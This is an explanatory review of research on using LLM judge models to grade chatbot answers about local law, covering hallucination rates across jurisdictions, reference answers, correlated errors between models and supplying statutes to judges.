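# Using judge models to grade legal harms in small jurisdictions

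## What a judge model must know to grade a legal harm

A judge model is a large language model that grades another model's output, called the candidate answer. To measure how well a chatbot answers legal questions, a developer collects hundreds or thousands of its answers and sends each one to the judge model with the question and grading instructions. The judge model returns a grade, usually with a short explanation. The usual name for this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which dealt with general-purpose chatbots in English. The practice has since spread to law. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 Chinese competition in which a model scored legal consultations, partly on whether they cited the right provisions.

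The main reason to use a judge model is that lawyers are expensive. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 practising lawyers grade model-written work on 30 tasks of the kind that large American law firms handle. The roughly 3,000 grades took 242 hours, which they valued at about $48,500, and a developer may want to repeat such an exercise for every new version of a model. In a place with a few hundred lawyers, of whom perhaps a dozen handle tenancy disputes, the shortage of qualified graders may be a bigger obstacle than money. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research that uses judge models outside English, points out that automatic grading is most tempting where human experts are scarce, but researchers have mostly checked it against human grades in English.

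The simplest grade is pass or fail. A judge model can also award points using a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain and how many points each item is worth, or compare two answers and name the better one. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, each judge model gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a test of legal reasoning in Greek, uses points because the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of models under test.

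Preferences still have advantages over rubric scores. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers needed a median of 1.9 minutes to give a preference and 4.7 to give a rubric score, and their preferences recovered the intended order of quality far better (a mean rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15). But the researchers created that order by prompting one model to write with more or less depth, precision and nuance, and they estimate that about two thirds of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with answer length. The result is therefore more about polish than truth. Preferences also have a simpler defect for grading legal harm, which is that one answer is still preferred when both give the wrong deadline.

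### Three kinds of legal harm

Legal harm is damage from an output that misstates local law or procedure, or helps with something local law forbids. A jurisdiction is any territory with its own body of law, such as a country, state or city. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) observe in *Place Matters* that the law ordinary people ask about (family, work, housing) mostly varies along national and often local boundaries. A lawyer who gets an invented or outdated rule from a chatbot can look it up, but Hu and colleagues note that a layperson often lacks the expertise to check.

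The most familiar kind of harm is misstating a person's rights. For example, a chatbot tells an employee that she isn't entitled to notice pay when she is, so she doesn't ask for it.

Guidance that describes a legal right correctly but gets the administrative procedure wrong can do as much damage as guidance that misstates the right. For example, it might lead someone with a valid claim to a benefit to send an old form to the wrong office a week late. Such details often appear in an agency's circulars and web pages rather than in a statute, and the agency can change them without a legislative vote, so they are harder for a grader to confirm.

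A chatbot can also help with an act that is lawful in one place and forbidden in another. In some American states a person may record a phone call without telling the other side, and in others that is a crime. Instructions for secretly recording a call may be entirely accurate, so a judge model that checks only for false statements will find none. It needs the user's location and the law that applies there. If it applies the law of the wrong place, it can also reject lawful help.

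In an invented case, a tenant in a state of two million people moves out and asks a chatbot how long the landlord may keep the deposit. State law gives the landlord 14 days to return it, and the tenant has 28 days from moving out to sue over it. The chatbot politely answers that the landlord has 30 days and sensibly suggests keeping photographs of the flat.

To grade this, the judge model has to read the answer correctly, which is the easy part in a major language, and know the local rule, 14 days. It also has to work out how much harm the mistake could do. Here the tenant may lose the whole deposit, because the right to sue ends on day 28 and a tenant who waits until day 30 is too late. Had the chatbot answered ten days, the tenant would have sent a letter too early and lost nothing. The harm therefore depends on a second local rule, the deadline for suing, which the tenant never asked about.

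Errors can also look worse than they are. In one answer that Curran and colleagues collected, a model correctly stated that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days, but cited the wrong subsection of the Civil Code. The lawyers who marked the answer counted this as a minor fault. A judge model that weighs citations heavily might fail that answer and pass the 30-day one.

### Where the judge model gets the rule

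A judge model can get the 14-day rule from three places. One is memorised knowledge, meaning whatever the model can state from training alone. This requires nothing extra, and it is all the model has when the prompt contains only the question and the candidate answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compares this situation to a student grading an exam question they could not answer, without the answer key. The study used mathematics, reasoning and finance questions and measured agreement with human graders by kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged answers to questions it could not answer itself, its kappa was 0.21. With a correct answer written by a person in the prompt, its kappa was 0.67. Newer models can answer many more questions than GPT-4o could, so the problem arises less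 often, but questions about obscure local rules may well be among those they still cannot answer.

The evaluator can instead supply a reference answer that someone has confirmed is correct, or a rubric that contains the rule, so that the judge model only has to compare. The rubric must state the rule itself, as in "gives 14 days as the deadline", because a line such as "gives the correct deadline" leaves the judge model to rely on its memory. Writing such material is slow. Legal experts spent an average of three hours on each item in *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal practice. Having a model write the reference answers is faster but risky. When Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark, 15 were wrong or inconsistent. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that a judge model may set aside even a correct reference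 answer when it conflicts with memorised knowledge.

The remaining option is to put the statute itself in the prompt, or to let the judge model search for it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much source text helps, though on general material and not on law. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, where 0.5 is chance. On one collection of labelled claims, three judge models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it did not make up for the missing source. Supplying only the tenth or so of the document closest to the claims in question gave nearly all of the improvement, which suggests that a judge may not need the full text of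 a long statute, such as a 200-page tenancy act.

The document has to be the right one, however. A plausible but wrong text of the same length raised the number of false complaints per sound answer from 12.4 to 20.9. A search that returns the neighbouring state's tenancy act, or last year's version of the local one, would supply such a text. Kumar and colleagues also found that a reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer, but on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a reference summary to the source undid most of the source's benefit. A question about a deposit deadline resembles the single-answer case. "What can I do about my landlord?" is probably more like the summaries, so the statute may be more useful there than a reference answer.

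### What makes a jurisdiction small

Memorised knowledge of a rule depends on how much text about it was in the training data, so a small jurisdiction is best defined as one whose law appears little in that data, whether because few people live there, its authorities publish little, or its language has few users. Nobody outside the AI companies can count that text directly. Curran and colleagues use population as a rough stand-in. California has 39 million people, and New South Wales, the Australian state that contains Sydney, has 8 million. They suggest this gap partly explains why models produced more legal hallucinations (statements about the law that do not match the law in force) for Sydney than for Los Angeles.

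On this definition, a state of eight million people in a rich, English-speaking country can count as small. It can also be small for one area of law and not for another. Australia's main employment statute is federal, so a judge model grading an answer about dismissal in Sydney can draw on text about the whole country. The state sets tenancy law, and the local council may set parking rules. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a jurisdiction is small separately for each body of rules. A judge model's accuracy on a country's labour code is weak evidence of its accuracy on that country's rent rules.

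### Why the failure is hard to see

An answer that states a wrong legal rule usually reads as well as one that states the right rule. Nothing in the sentence "The landlord has 30 days" shows that the correct period is 14 days. Kumar and colleagues give an example from outside law. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the three passages it had retrieved did not settle the cost, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge model found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only the reply, but flagged the error once it saw the passages.

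The problem is worse if the judge model has learned the same wrong rule as the candidate. Suppose the period is 30 days in several large jurisdictions, and both models learned mainly from text about those jurisdictions. The judge model then passes the candidate's answer of 30 days because it matches the rule it learned, and it may add a confident explanation.

There is good evidence that models share errors in general. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. When one model judged another, these shared errors inflated the scores of candidates weaker than the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025),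 in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judge models favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Asking several judge models from different companies and trusting them when they agree is only a partial remedy, because the models tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent versions of GPT, Claude and Grok on general preference questions. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors. A panel of *n* judges with average error correlation *ρ* carries roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, which is 1.4 for these three models.

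Both Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues used general questions, so the size of the effect for the law of small jurisdictions is a guess. There is little reason to expect a smaller effect there, because the models have so little correct local text to make their answers differ.

### False passes, false alarms and kappa

To find such errors, someone has to compare the judge model's grades with expert grades, meaning grades from a person qualified in the law of the jurisdiction concerned. A false pass is an answer that the judge model accepts and the expert marks as wrong or harmful. A false alarm is an answer that the judge model rejects and the expert marks as correct or harmless. Here are invented counts for 1,000 candidate answers, 50 of them harmful:

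| | Expert: harmful | Expert: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model rejects | 10 | 30 (false alarms) | 40 |
| Judge model accepts | 40 (false passes) | 920 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge model agrees with the expert on 93% of the 1,000 answers, but it accepts four of every five harmful ones. A program that accepted every answer would agree with the expert 95% of the time, because the expert judged only 5% of the answers harmful.

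Kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = 1 − (1 − *p*ₒ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader accepts and rejects. In the table, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.04 for joint rejections plus 0.95 × 0.96 for joint acceptances, or 0.914, so kappa is about 0.19. The program that accepts everything gets exactly 0. The two lawyers who marked answers for Curran and colleagues reached 0.66 with each other, so even qualified people fall well short of 1.

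Averages can mislead in a similar way. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports on a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, with people and a judge model both grading correctness from 0 to 2. The average grades were fairly close, with the judge model more generous at 1.44 than the people at 1.24, but agreement on individual answers was low (kappa 0.144). Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same generosity in three languages, which suggests that a judge model without the local rule will err towards passing answers it should fail.

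Kappa changes with the share of harmful answers in the test, even when the judge model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a much better judge model catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. Its kappa is 0.75 if half the answers in the test are harmful, but about 0.55 if one in twenty is. Kappa also counts a false pass and a false alarm as equally bad, although a false pass is worse for someone like the tenant who lost the deposit. It is more useful to report the two error rates separately. With enough expert grades to estimate them, an evaluator can also correct the overall harm rate that the judge model reports.

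## How much models know about the law of different places

The most direct way to find out how much a judge model has memorised about the law of a given place is to ask it questions about that law, without providing documents, and check the answers.

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on cases from the American federal courts. It sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of court and asked questions such as who wrote the opinion and whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below. On questions with an answer in a legal database, error rates ran from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2). The models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts, where most litigants start. Among the appeal courts, they did better on the circuits containing California and New York than on those in the middle of the country. But the differences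 between circuits were small, with error rates between roughly 68% and 76%, and the models did worst on the influential D.C. Circuit.

Those percentages are out of date. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that models have improved greatly since then, although prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026. Later work also shows that models mostly know prominent law better than obscure law.

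### The same problems in three cities

Comparing countries is harder than comparing courts within one country, because statute books differ in size and subject. If a model scores 60% on one country's statutes and 50% on another's, the second country's provisions may just be harder. To avoid this problem, Curran and colleagues used functionalism, an approach from comparative law that starts from a practical problem people have everywhere and compares how each legal system solves it.

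They took 100 posts from a Reddit forum for legal advice, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and rewrote each as a one- or two-sentence scenario ending in a question. They removed words that revealed the location, such as "DMV". Then they set every scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and gave it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models behind the leading consumer chatbots of late 2024. Each model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision that supported its answer, and summarise that provision.

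The models often gave different responses to the same query, so the researchers ran each query ten times and graded only the most common response, which left 900 responses. Two of the authors, both qualified lawyers, looked up the cited provisions and graded each summary as accurate, a minor hallucination (right in most essential respects) or a major one. They did not grade the answer itself, but in all except 22 cases they could confirm that it addressed the question and that the summary supported at least part of it.

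The table shows the share of responses that contained a hallucination.

| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, any hallucination | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| All questions, major hallucination | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Housing questions, any hallucination | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Employment questions, any hallucination | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The models did no worse on employment in Sydney than in Los Angeles, but far worse on housing. This fits the split in Australia between federal employment law and state tenancy law. Responses that cited the federal employment statute had a hallucination rate of 0.394, while all 32 responses that cited the New South Wales tenancy statute were wrong in some way. Some of those 32 may only have misnumbered a subsection, so not all of them would have misled a tenant. Still, the models and graders were the same for both statutes,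 so they are unlikely to explain the contrast.

Population, which Curran and colleagues offer as a partial explanation for the gap between Los Angeles and Sydney, can't fully explain the models' results. The models did worse in London than in Los Angeles, even though the law of England and Wales covers around 60 million people and California's covers 39 million. Another possible reason is how each place arranges its law. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, where a few large codes cover most everyday problems, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. A model may find the right section more easily when nearly all of family law is in one code.

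The study did not test either explanation. It also covered only three large English-speaking cities, and AI companies have since replaced all three models. The authors expect higher error rates in smaller places with less widely used languages. This is plausible but still a conjecture.

The researchers counted replies that no written law applied as free of hallucination, which affects the comparison between models. Gemini gave this reply in 75 of its 300 responses, GPT-4o in 10 and Claude in one. Without these replies, Gemini's overall hallucination rate rises from 0.53 to 0.71, and it goes from second best to clearly the worst. The order of the cities stays the same, with rates of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.68.

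Only 0.5% of responses cited a law that did not exist. Far more often, the law was real but the section was wrong, or the summary did not match the section. For example, one response for Sydney cited section 176 of a real New South Wales statute for the claim that a court may issue an arrest warrant when a defendant fails to appear, but that section covers applications by offenders whose correction orders or parole have been revoked. A judge model that only checks whether the cited statute exists would miss nearly all of these errors.

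Across the ten repeated runs, the more often a model repeated its most common response word for word, the less likely that response was to contain a hallucination. The rank correlation between the number of repeats and the hallucination rate was -0.89, and -0.94 for major hallucinations, where -1 would mean that the rate fell at every step. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o alone (-0.60). These figures describe average rates at each level of repetition, so an answer repeated ten times can still be wrong. Dahl and colleagues used contradictions between two runs to detect errors, but they could report only a minimum error rate because a model that repeats the same false statement doesn't contradict itself. An evaluator might still use repetition to decide which answers a lawyer should look at first.

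### National tests from 2026

Newer tests mostly cover one country each. Their questions and scoring differ, so their scores are of little use for judging whether models know Norwegian law better than Colombian law. The tests do show what more recent models get wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions covering ten areas of law. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, which had four options each, accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. The other 737 questions required a written answer, and GPT-5.4 had the highest average correctness score, at 0.451.

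Two judge models compared each answer with an expert's reference answer and gave partial credit for matching content. An answer could lose points for leaving something out or for adding material that the reference lacked, so the result does not mean that 55% of the answers were false. A separate check suggests that automatic scores of this kind can be harsh. A legal expert and two students graded a sample and considered 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while another judge model working from the reference answers rated 8.8% useful.

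The figures on citations are easier to interpret. Of 5,140 citations in the written answers, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist. These proportions are similar to those in the three cities. The share of correct citations varied widely between models, from 23.1% for an Nvidia model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also classified the citations, but the human team checked a sample of the cited provisions and agreed with its classifications in 91% of cases.

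Models had the most trouble with exact facts. Seven of the ten hardest written questions asked for a judge's name or an article number, and four of those seven were about a single 2022 statute on conciliation. Models averaged 0.51 on questions about the distinction between two legal concepts, but 0.28 on questions about whether a provision existed. Administrative law had the lowest average score for written answers (0.31) and tied with procedural law for the lowest multiple-choice accuracy (0.71). This is a problem for grading legal harm because a wrong deadline or office is an error of exact fact, often about administrative procedure.

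A few questions were unfair to the models because they referred to a document that nobody had supplied or to court rulings that came after the models' training data ended. Better questions would have raised the scores a little. But users also ask about recent law, so a judge model grading from memory would have the same problem with new rulings.

In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) tested models only on exact facts. Each of the 880 questions in the main analysis asked for one number in Norwegian law on a stated date, such as an amount in kroner, a tax rate or an age limit. A program extracted the questions and correct values from open data published by Lovdata, a Norwegian legal database. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right number 46.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 40.2% of the time.

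Only 6.5% of each model's answers were outdated, meaning that they had been correct before the law changed. Of the 408 other wrong numbers that Opus 5.5 gave, 359 appeared nowhere in the provision's recorded history, so the model seems to have guessed plausible figures. It did much better on percentages (70.8% correct) than on amounts in kroner (32.9%), perhaps because rates tend to be round numbers and change less often.

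Many of these questions were about past years, going back to 2001, and few chatbot users would ask what a benefit was worth in 2009. The test also left out deadlines. So 46.7% is not an estimate of how often the model would be right about a tenant's problem today. The small difference between versions is more informative. In a second run on the same questions, Opus 4.5 scored 45.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 43.9%. The margins of error are about ten points either way, and the settings were not identical, but these results show no sign that newer versions are quickly learning the details of Norwegian law. Smaller models did far worse. Google's Gemma 4 31B got 11.7% right, and 82% of the time it gave a wrong number that did not match an old value either.

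Models can also know some parts of a country's law better than others. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every statute and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers. The hallucination rate was 14.8% for statutes and 66.9% for precedents. In criminal procedure, which had the fewest citations, the rate was 41.4% for statutes and precedents combined. On this evidence, Japan may count as a small jurisdiction for case law, even though it has more than 120 million people.

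None of these places is an extreme case. Norway has fewer than six million people, but it is rich and publishes its law as open data. Colombia has about 50 million and shares its language with some twenty other countries. Manrique and colleagues also describe an earlier test of 458 bar-exam-style questions from Bolivia, Colombia and Puerto Rico, which has about three million people. The best of five models got 79.7% right, but that figure combines all three places. Models would probably score lower on the law of a Pacific island state whose statutes exist only as scanned documents, though these tests don't measure how much lower.

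### Tests that supply the text

Many legal benchmarks give the model a document to work from, so their scores are much weaker evidence of memorised knowledge. *GreekBarBench*, for instance, is based on the Greek bar exam, which is open-book: candidates have the statutes in front of them and must find and apply the right articles.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) may seem to provide the comparison between countries that the national tests lack. It uses the same tasks on real court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, and a companion benchmark covers Ukraine. A model reads the first 6,000 characters of a decision and picks a label from a list. Depending on the country, the label is the type of court, the form of the document (such as a judgment or an order), the subject area or the outcome. In another task, the model extracts the provisions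 that the decision cites. The correct labels come from the official court registries.

The table shows the number of decisions in the two tasks that cover the most countries, and the range of scores across nine models. Each score is the kappa between a model's choices and the registry's labels.

| Country | Court type: decisions | Court type: kappa | Document form: decisions | Document form: kappa |
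|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 996 | 0.99–1.00 | 787 | 0.43–0.72 |
| Netherlands | 993 | 0.78–0.96 | 998 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Lithuania | 997 | 0.64–0.98 | no data | no data |
| Poland | 495 | 0.33–0.43 | 996 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Czech Republic | 332 | one court only | 666 | 0.36–0.91 |

The models scored much higher on the Lithuanian court task than on the Polish one, probably because the Polish task is awkward. Its categories include both "common" and "ordinary" courts, for example. Better knowledge of Lithuanian law is a less likely explanation, since Lithuania has fewer than three million people and Poland has more than 35 million, and the source collection has only 51,000 Lithuanian decisions compared with 2.83 million Polish ones. Scores on the remaining tasks were lower, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.47 for subject area in Lithuania and between 0.13 and 0.31 for outcome in France.

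The answer was often printed in the text. A French supreme court decision, for example, opens with the name of the court. Ovcharov wrote a keyword search that used no model and just looked for the label names near the top of the document. It got 96% of the Dutch document forms right, compared with 50% for always choosing the same label, and 84% of the French court types.

Ovcharov then blanked out the label names and ran the models again. Qwen3 32B's accuracy on Dutch document form fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to chance. Eight of the nine models lost accuracy significantly on most of the affected tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed. This harder version still mainly tests reading, because the models can see the rest of the document. Models whose training data ended before 2025 also did about as well on 2025 decisions as the other models' results would suggest. They could not have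 memorised those decisions, so the benchmark doesn't seem to draw much on memory.

An earlier release of the same benchmark shows that a scoring fault can look like ignorance of a small jurisdiction. The scoring program marked Czech answers wrong if the model spelled them with their proper accents. Reported accuracy on Czech document form ranged from 0.3% to 74.8% before this was corrected, and from 69.8% to 93.1% afterward. Ovcharov then withdrew several conclusions, including the claim that models could not understand the Czech labels without examples. Anyone who finds a score near zero for a little-used language should read some of the answers before concluding that the model knows nothing.

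A model that reads legal text well is still useful, since an evaluator can give it the statute. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, adding legal text of any kind to the prompt raised a model's score by 0.8 to 2.4 points on a ten-point scale. For laws that had since changed, scores fell by only about 0.25 points on average when the prompt contained the current text instead of the version that applied. That average could hide a large loss on the few questions where the amendment changed the answer, such as a deadline that went from 28 days to 14. Retrieval also does not make a model good at legal work. On a Polish exam for public procurement adjudicators, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports scores of up to 88.4% on the knowledge test with retrieval, but no more than 37 points out of 100 for a written judgment.

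A low score in Thai or Lithuanian might reflect trouble with the language rather than with the law. Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, tested older Gemini and Llama models on tasks in 15 languages, including European Union texts and Swiss law exams. Models tended to do better in languages whose syntax resembles that of English. Results in English were the most stable, but not always the most accurate. Nicolaysen's test, a narrower check, asked the same questions in Norwegian's two written standards, Bokmål and the much less common Nynorsk. Accuracy differed by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Translating the questions into English would probably not have helped, because the missing knowledge was of the numbers themselves.

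### From answering questions to grading answers

A model that knows 60% of the relevant rules will not necessarily grade 60% of answers correctly. Grading could be easier than answering, because the judge model only has to recognise a correct rule, not produce it. GPT-5.4 chose the right option in 86% of the Colombian multiple-choice questions, although its written answers averaged only 0.451. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but recognition does seem easier. In a multiple-choice question, though, one option is always right and the model can compare it with the others. A judge model usually sees a single answer, such as "30 days", without any alternatives.

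The larger problem is again that models share errors. In the Colombian test, models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Using a judge from another company may not help much. The strongest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai answered more like one another than like weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.5 resembled Gemini more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5.

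In an invented example, a candidate answers 100 questions about local deadlines and gets 60 right. Two judge models would each give the correct deadline for 60 of the questions, but not the same 60. Each judge rejects any answer that differs from its own. When a judge and the candidate are both wrong, they give the same wrong deadline four times out of five.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
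| Knows the deadline where the candidate is right (60 questions) | 50 | 30 |
| Knows the deadline where the candidate is wrong (40 questions) | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 10 | 30 |
| False passes | 24 | 8 |

These two judges would get the same score on a test of legal knowledge, but Judge A passes 24 of the 40 wrong answers and Judge B passes only eight. Judge A would also agree with an expert slightly more often overall, at 66% against 62%. Real judge models are probably more like Judge A, given how strongly errors overlapped in Colombia.

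When judge models don't clearly remember a legal rule, they may instead grade an answer by how well it responds to the question, which is almost useless as a guide to whether it is correct. Manrique and colleagues had a model rate the relevance of all 11,055 written answers separately from their correctness, and found a correlation of 0.08 between relevance and correctness. Across the 15 models, those with the most relevant answers tended, if anything, to be less correct.

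Ideally, a judge model would decline to grade when it doesn't know the relevant rule, but Nicolaysen's results suggest that evaluators can't count on this from one version to the next. For 36 values that took effect after both models' training data ended, Opus 4.5 gave no usable number 30 times, probably because it often declined to guess, while Opus 4.6 gave a number 35 times. Evaluators who want a judge model to decline in such cases should at least offer "cannot tell" as a grade and check how often the model uses it on rules it could not have seen.

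A model can grade badly even when the task requires no legal knowledge. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) used two judge models to check machine translations of 199 Bangladesh bar exam questions from Bangla into English. To test the judges, researchers planted 16 obvious errors by substituting answer options. The weaker judge caught three. The stronger judge also flagged 29 unaltered translations, some of which may have contained real mistakes. The judges' scores on an exam in Bangladeshi law would not have predicted either result, so an evaluator also has to test the judge model on answers with known errors.

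## Controlled experiments on judges that lack the facts or disbelieve them

A judge model that accepts a wrong legal deadline may never have learned the rule, or it may have had the rule in its prompt but graded from memory. Putting the rule in the prompt helps in the first case but does little in the second. Controlled experiments can tell these failures apart by changing what the judge sees while keeping the questions and candidate answers the same. Most of these experiments use trivia, science, finance or news, so how far their results apply to law is partly guesswork.

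### Questions the judge cannot answer

Other judges besides GPT-4o also graded badly on questions they could not answer themselves. Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with correct answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Experts graded 1,200 answers from six models, five of which also served as judges. The table shows the kappa between the experts and each of the four judges other than GPT-4o when the judges graded one answer at a time.

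| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: expert reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own reference | Could not answer: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

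The missing fact seems to be the main cause of low agreement on hard questions. If the answers were simply hard to grade, a correct reference answer would not have raised agreement so much. The reference also mattered more than the size of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with an expert's reference could grade better than the much stronger GPT-4o without one.

Evaluators sometimes ask the judge to write its own reference answer first, which helps only if the judge knows the answer. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair using its own reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it could not. With no reference, its kappa on the questions it could not answer was 0.30.

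A local lawyer might not have to write every reference from scratch. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its human-verified answers worked almost as well as references written by people (an average kappa of 0.61 against 0.69). But the lawyer still has to check them. When Krumdick and colleagues edited good references to make them wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, well below the 0.46 that judges reached with no reference, so a reference that gives last year's deadline could be worse than none.

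These results should apply fairly well to questions with one right answer, such as those about deposit deadlines and benefit amounts. They apply less well to whether a dismissal was reasonable. The finance questions were designed to be unambiguous, and the researchers still left out the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

### When a source or a reference helps

Kumar and colleagues tested judges on seven public benchmarks, which cover question answering, translation, news summaries, instruction following, fact checking and arithmetic. In the basic design, the same judge read the same output twice, once with the source material and once without it. On two of the benchmarks, they compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges.

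The missing source again mattered more than the choice of judge on a collection of answers with marked errors. Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while the lowest score for any judge with it was 0.336. (F1 combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its complaints that are right.) Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three judges can't establish a ceiling, and a model with a better memory might need the source less often.

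The table shows the judge's balanced accuracy, which a reference answer lowered on news summaries and raised on questions with one correct answer.

| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

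With the news article in the prompt, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. Adding a good reference summary raised this to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged true sentences that the reference left out. The same could happen with legal answers. If the reference advice for a tenant is to apply to the tribunal, and a candidate answer also correctly mentions a free mediation office, a judge that treats the reference as complete may reject the better answer.

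On single-answer questions, the reference helps the judge more than the source does, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference than with the source (88.2% against 85.0%).

### How much text to supply

In Kumar and colleagues' test of short extracts, the judge saw only the three sentences nearest each claim. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw everything. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per sound answer, which missed the target the researchers had set in advance. Removing those three sentences and keeping the other 89% nearly tripled the false complaints.

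Selecting only the relevant sentences is probably riskier with statutes than with these passages. Section 12 of a tenancy act may set the 14-day deadline while section 40 exempts lodgers, and a search for sentences about deposits could miss the exemption. Supplying whole sections, with the definitions and exceptions they refer to, seems safer. Some extra text does little damage. When the true source was mixed with up to ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors found fell by only two to five percentage points. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer.

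The judge graded less accurately when it had to restate a long document first. On one set of summaries, restating lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most restatements were faithful. Giving the judge the source had only raised accuracy from 0.689 to 0.700 on that set, so a judge may fail to use a document it is given.

Translation was another exception. Showing the judge the English source reduced the share of errors it found in translations into other languages by 7 to 11 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the source turned the judge's attention to meaning in a language it reads less well. They tested this with only one family of judges, but the result is a reason to check separately whether a judge can use a statute in a little-used language.

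Their theory also predicted less than they had hoped, with only 32 of the 81 specific predictions they tested meeting the numerical threshold they had set beforehand. The difference between judges with and without the source was among the results that held up best.

### Judges that can search

An evaluator who doesn't have the statute can let the judge look for it. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that splits a long answer into individual facts and checks each one by web search. They tested it on pairs of long answers in which people had planted errors in one answer of each pair.

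With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. A more elaborate prompt, which had the model write its own answer first, reached 78% without search, and search added only two points. The model had apparently learned many of these facts but needed a prompt that made it use them. A prompt can't elicit a rule the model never learned, so search may help more for small jurisdictions than it did here.

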